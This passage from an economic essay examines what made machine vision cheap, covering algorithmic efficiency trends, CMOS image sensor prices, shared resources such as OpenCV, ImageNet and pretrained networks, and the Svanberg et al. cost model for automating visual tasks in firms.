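| Inference for a fixed score on science questions (language models) | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| Training to a fixed performance (language models) | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Training to a fixed accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Training, counting only gains independent of scale (language models) | 1.09-fold | 8 years |

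The top three agree well, but they come from years in which both computing and research staff were growing fast. Tadepalli estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time total research effort doubles. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of effort would take longer than the last. A field with ten years of work behind it would need another ten years for the next doubling and twenty for the one after.

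Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI systems could avoid this slowdown by doing the research themselves on a fixed stock of chips. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential obstacles.

If chips stopped improving, the effect on cheap cameras would depend mostly on whether software kept improving at the same rate. Suppose a detector needs ten times the speed an affordable board provides. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed per picture to match AlexNet halved about every 15 months. If that rate continued and chips also improved 1.3-fold a year, the detector would run in real time after about 2.8 years. If chips stopped improving but software did not slow down, it would take about 4.2 years. If software progress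 also fell to half its former rate, because researchers could no longer count on ever larger computers for training and experiments, it would take about 8.3 years.

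## What else had to become cheap?

Besides a detector that keeps up with live video, a working system needs someone to buy the camera, label pictures of the things it should recognise, connect its output to a machine or a person, and fix it when conditions change. A Raspberry Pi with a Coral stick costs about $140 and can run a detector on live video. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that building a vision system to take over one task in a firm costs about $1.8 million. The spread of machine vision may therefore depend less on fast chips than on costs a developer pays once for each new application.

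### Cameras

Most electronic cameras of the 1980s used charge-coupled devices (CCDs). Light frees electrons in each pixel, and the chip passes each pixel's charge from neighbour to neighbour to a corner, where a circuit measures it. Fossum (2013), in *Camera-on-a-Chip*, compares this to people on a football field handing buckets of rainwater along a line. A charge may pass through thousands of pixels, and any loss on the way spoils the picture. Preventing losses takes special manufacturing steps and high voltages, so makers had to put most of the control circuits on other chips. The electronics often used 1 to 5 watts.

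In the early 1990s, Eric Fossum's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wanted smaller cameras for spacecraft. The group built a sensor with a few transistors in every pixel, so that each pixel measures its own charge. Ordinary chip factories can make such a sensor with CMOS, the standard process for processors and memory, and can put the control circuits on the same chip. The whole camera then needs only tens of milliwatts.

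JPL's *New Imaging Sensor Shrinks Cameras to the Size of a Chip* (1995) gave a price of about $1,000 per million pixels for CCDs made in small numbers, and Fossum expected the new CMOS sensors to bring that below $200. His 2013 account gives a much lower CCD price for 1994, about $50 per million pixels, presumably for sensors made in bulk. By 2013 CMOS sensors sold for about $1 per million pixels.

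A 50-fold fall in 19 years is a halving every 3.4 years, whereas Moore's law would have given a fall of about 700-fold. The average price of a whole sensor has since settled at around $3. EDACafe (2022) reported a forecast that 6.1 billion sensors would sell for $18.6 billion that year. For 2024, *CMOS imaging sensors market bounces back to growth* (2025) gives sales of $23.2 billion, and Yole Group's *Camera modules reimagined* counts 7 billion camera modules, or a little over $3 in sensor sales per module.

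Moore's law in the strict sense did make these sensors possible. Peter Noble, an engineer at the British company Plessey, described pixels with their own amplifiers in 1968, but the transistors of the time were too unstable. Fossum (1997) explains in *CMOS Image Sensors* that the better type of pixel was about 20 times as wide as the smallest feature a factory could make, so a pixel 10 micrometres wide needed a half-micrometre process. Halving the feature size would halve the pixel's width, but makers can't shrink pixels indefinitely, because a pixel has to catch light and a lens can focus only so finely.

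Much of the later fall in price probably came from selling more sensors. In the late 1980s a company that sold a million CCDs a year counted as a success. By 2013 manufacturers were making more than a billion CMOS cameras a year, mostly for phones and similar devices. Phone buyers paid for factories that also benefit other camera buyers, such as farmers who use cameras to count insects.

### Shared code, pictures and networks

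Gary Bradski started OpenCV, the free vision library, while working at Intel in the 1990s. Gregori (2011), in *Introduction To Computer Vision Using OpenCV*, describes its original purpose as showing how hardware could speed up certain algorithms. Bradski and Kaehler (2008), in *Learning OpenCV*, trace it to an Intel research programme to promote applications that need a lot of processing, such as real-time ray tracing, a way of drawing realistic scenes. Intel made its money from processors, and free software that gave people a reason to want faster ones would help sell them.

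One of the two authors had noticed on university visits that the best groups, such as the MIT Media Lab, passed their vision code from student to student, so that nobody had to start from nothing. OpenCV offered the same head start to everyone. Intel released a test version in 2000 and version 1.0 in 2006. Linux Today's *Intel & Computer Vision Researchers Deliver Software Technology* reprints an announcement in which Fred Pollack, the director of Intel's microprocessor laboratory, hoped the library would "hasten the day when computer vision can be used in consumer products".

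Labelled pictures were harder to share because somebody first had to pay for the labels. Fei-Fei Li's group, then at Princeton University, presented ImageNet in 2009. The group took the names of things from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and used search engines to find pictures for each name. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the thing named. The collection grew to about 14 million pictures, of which the usual recognition test uses 1.28 million for training. Those alone would cost about $200,000 at 16 cents each, the price Svanberg and colleagues assign to a "cheap" step in collecting data.

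Few developers even need to repeat the training on ImageNet, because researchers publish networks that have already been through it. A developer can download one and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of pictures. R-CNN was trained this way in 2013, first on ImageNet and then on the much smaller PASCAL VOC set. The early layers detect edges and textures that are useful for almost any picture, so the network mainly has to learn from the new pictures which combinations matter.

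Sharing code and trained models doesn't make a given network faster. EfficientNet-B0 needs about 0.78 billion operations per picture whether a developer trains it from scratch or downloads it. OpenCV is a partial exception, since its tuned routines can run faster than a beginner's own code. Sharing mainly reduces the cost of building a first working version. Dividing the gains between hardware and software by operations or seconds per frame leaves out that saving.

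### When does replacing a worker pay?

Svanberg and colleagues asked how much visual work in the United States it would be worth handing to computers. They searched a government database of occupations and found 420 tasks that a vision system could in principle do, such as checking products for defects. They then recruited people who knew the jobs through an online survey and asked for the worst error rate at which a worker would still count as qualified. For each task and each size of firm, they compared five years of wages and benefits with the cost of a system that was just as accurate:

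cost = engineering + labelled pictures + training + five years of (upkeep + retraining + running).

They assume yearly retraining because accuracy falls as the world changes. They also count future costs at a 5% annual discount.

Most of the money goes to people. The engineering figures come from a 2021 case study, in which six engineers from IBM and four from the client spent six months on a project. Their work cost $1,765,000, and maintenance cost another $243,000 a year.

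Labelled pictures can cost more than the engineers if the system has to be very accurate. In the formula that the study uses, the number of pictures grows with

(1 ÷ error rate)^8.3,

so halving the errors takes about 320 times as many. The researchers warn that the formula rests on systems with accuracies up to 95%, while about 40% of the tasks need more.

In the study's example, bakers spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't gone off. For a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 a year, a computer could save about $14,000 a year in wages, far too little to pay for a system. To see what scale would be enough, suppose that the check sorts ingredients into ten equally common categories, that 92% accuracy will do (the average requirement in the survey), and that each labelled picture costs $2.43, the study's price when taking and labelling it are both moderately expensive.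 Under the formula, the system would then need about 12,300 pictures.

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Building the system | $1,765,000 |
| Maintenance | $1,104,000 |
| Labelled pictures, including retraining | $166,000 |
| Computing for training | A few cents |
| Running the system, per full-time job replaced | $2,600 |

The study's estimate of the computing cost of training is too low. It counts one multiply-and-add pair per parameter of VGG-19, a large network from 2014, but a convolution reuses its parameters, so VGG-19 needs more than a hundred times as many pairs. Correcting this would raise the cost to roughly $10, which makes no difference to the total.

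A full-time baker costs about $316,000 over the five years, including benefits. The system therefore pays for itself when it replaces 9.7 full-time jobs of checking, which at 6% of each baker's time takes a firm with 161 bakers. The same calculation shows how much each cost matters:

| Change | Bakers needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 161 |
| Free computing | 160 |
| Computing ten times as expensive | 174 |
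| 95% accuracy instead of 92% | 595 |
| Two part-time engineers, free pictures and free computing | 38 |

The study leaves out device prices because it assumes the firm rents computing over the internet. A $140 board for each of the 161 bakers would add about $23,000, less than 1% of the total.

Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and only 23% of that pay would be worth automating if each firm had to build its own system. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. Changing only the price of computing, from $0.34 an hour to $0.10 or $1, had little effect on the results.

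| Assumption | Share of vision pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 23% |
| A system worth twice as much as the worker's output | 30% |
| Most favourable change to any single cost | 33% |
| Small engineering team, free pictures and computing | 49% |
| One system for the whole US economy | 88% |

Falling prices make automation worthwhile for more tasks only slowly, because the remaining tasks are spread over many small firms and need much cheaper systems. If the whole cost of a system fell by 50% a year from 2022, tasks that account for half of the pay for vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Chips are the part of a system most likely to keep getting cheaper, but they were already a tiny share of its cost.

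The engineering figures are the weakest part of the study. They come from a single demand-forecasting project that did not involve vision, and IBM's engineers, at $40,000 a month each, account for more than 80% of the building cost. IBM also helped to fund the study through a joint laboratory with MIT. A firm that hired cheaper engineers would break even sooner, though the study's low estimate, at a fifth of the base figure, still left the share worth automating at no more than 33%. The study also considers only systems that replace a worker, which excludes many uses of cheap vision, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

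### Newer estimates and general models

Two years later, much of the same team published *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which considers systems that do part of a task and leave the hard cases to people. They fine-tuned a vision transformer in 80 set-ups, varying the number of categories, the number of pictures and the size of the network. On a task with two categories, a small set-up could take over about 80% of the work, and a medium one 91%. With 500 categories, the figures were 35% and 75%. Most of the workplace tasks the team examined have fewer than ten categories, so modest networks are often good enough.

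The share of vision pay worth automating within single firms was nevertheless lower than before, at 10.8%, including 8.4 percentage points from partial automation. One likely reason is that the newer survey collected workers' typical error rate, a stricter standard than the worst acceptable one. The team also split many jobs into separate judgements, such as about 20 for inspecting a light truck. If all the firms in an industry group shared one system, the figure would rise to 96.7%.

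That jump from 10.8% to 96.7% assumes that sharing costs nothing. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that the jump would come quickly. Firms may refuse to release their pictures, a system that reads X-rays of broken bones may not work on ultrasound scans, and a seller has to persuade each customer separately. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers expect a burst of automation where it already pays, followed by a slower phase that depends on much cheaper systems or new ways of selling them.

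Vision-language models could change this by removing the need for fine-tuning, since a user can describe the task in words. Neither study measures how much these models have saved. Li and colleagues also took their prices for engineers, data and computing from the earlier study, so their result isn't evidence that these costs stayed the same. The 49% estimate assumes free pictures and computing and a small engineering team, so it roughly indicates what such a model could do for single firms. To go much beyond that estimate, a model would also have to reduce the engineering work, which AI systems that write code may already be doing.

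Some tasks will still need a firm's own pictures. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A general model's training data probably contains few pictures of those parts. Sending reference pictures with each request might help, but it would add computation.

### Would any of it have mattered without cheap processors?

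According to *Introduction to Embedded Vision and the OpenCV Library* (2012), an article from the embedded-vision industry, vision programs once needed expensive, bulky computers, which kept them mainly in factories and military equipment. The article says that cheap, powerful and efficient processors, along with sensors and memory, changed this. Companies that sell such chips have an interest in this account, but the study's own prices support part of it.

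Svanberg and colleagues put the cost of computing at $0.40 for each hour that a computer takes over from a worker, allowing for idle time. The baker costs about $35 an hour, 87 times as much. If computing per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, computing last cost as much as the baker sometime between about 2007 and 2010. Before then, the replacement would have lost money even if the engineering and pictures had been free. Moravec's robots faced the same problem, since supercomputer time cost at least 50 times as much as a human driver.

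The study suggests that expensive computing ruled out many applications until around the time of AlexNet, and that the costs of engineering and pictures have mattered more since. The date is only approximate, partly because the estimates are based on renting a whole graphics processor for every working hour, and many tasks need much less. An ordinary PC, for example, could find faces by 2001.

The number of copies sold matters as much as the date. The bakery system costs $3 million to build and maintain. Spread over a million cameras, that is $3 each, about the price of an image sensor. Using a chip that costs $10 more would then add $10 million, more than three times the cost of all the engineering. Spread over 100 cameras, the engineering costs $30,000 each, and the price of the chip hardly matters. Cheaper processors should therefore have done most to spread vision in phones and cars,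 while shared code and trained networks should have done most to spread it in specialised uses.

Adoption data could test this. If running costs hold firms back, small firms should be about as likely as large ones to use computer vision, because each pays in proportion to the work done. If one-off costs hold them back, large firms should adopt it first. Svanberg and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 6% of US firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms employed 18% of workers. This fits the one-off cost explanation, but the survey covered all kinds of AI, and large firms may also adopt earlier because they have more money and technical staff.

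A better test would compare how quickly vision spread to different tasks using the same chips at the same time. Free networks recognise people and vehicles well but are poor at recognising one company's machine parts. If cheap processors were enough, vision should have spread at similar rates in both tasks once the chips were fast enough. If shared pictures and networks mattered more, it should have spread first to counting people and vehicles.

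Camera sales can't settle the question. Of the 7 billion camera modules shipped in 2024, more than 250 million went into vehicles, many of them for driver-assistance systems. But about 96% went into phones and other consumer products, and people buy phone cameras mainly to take pictures.
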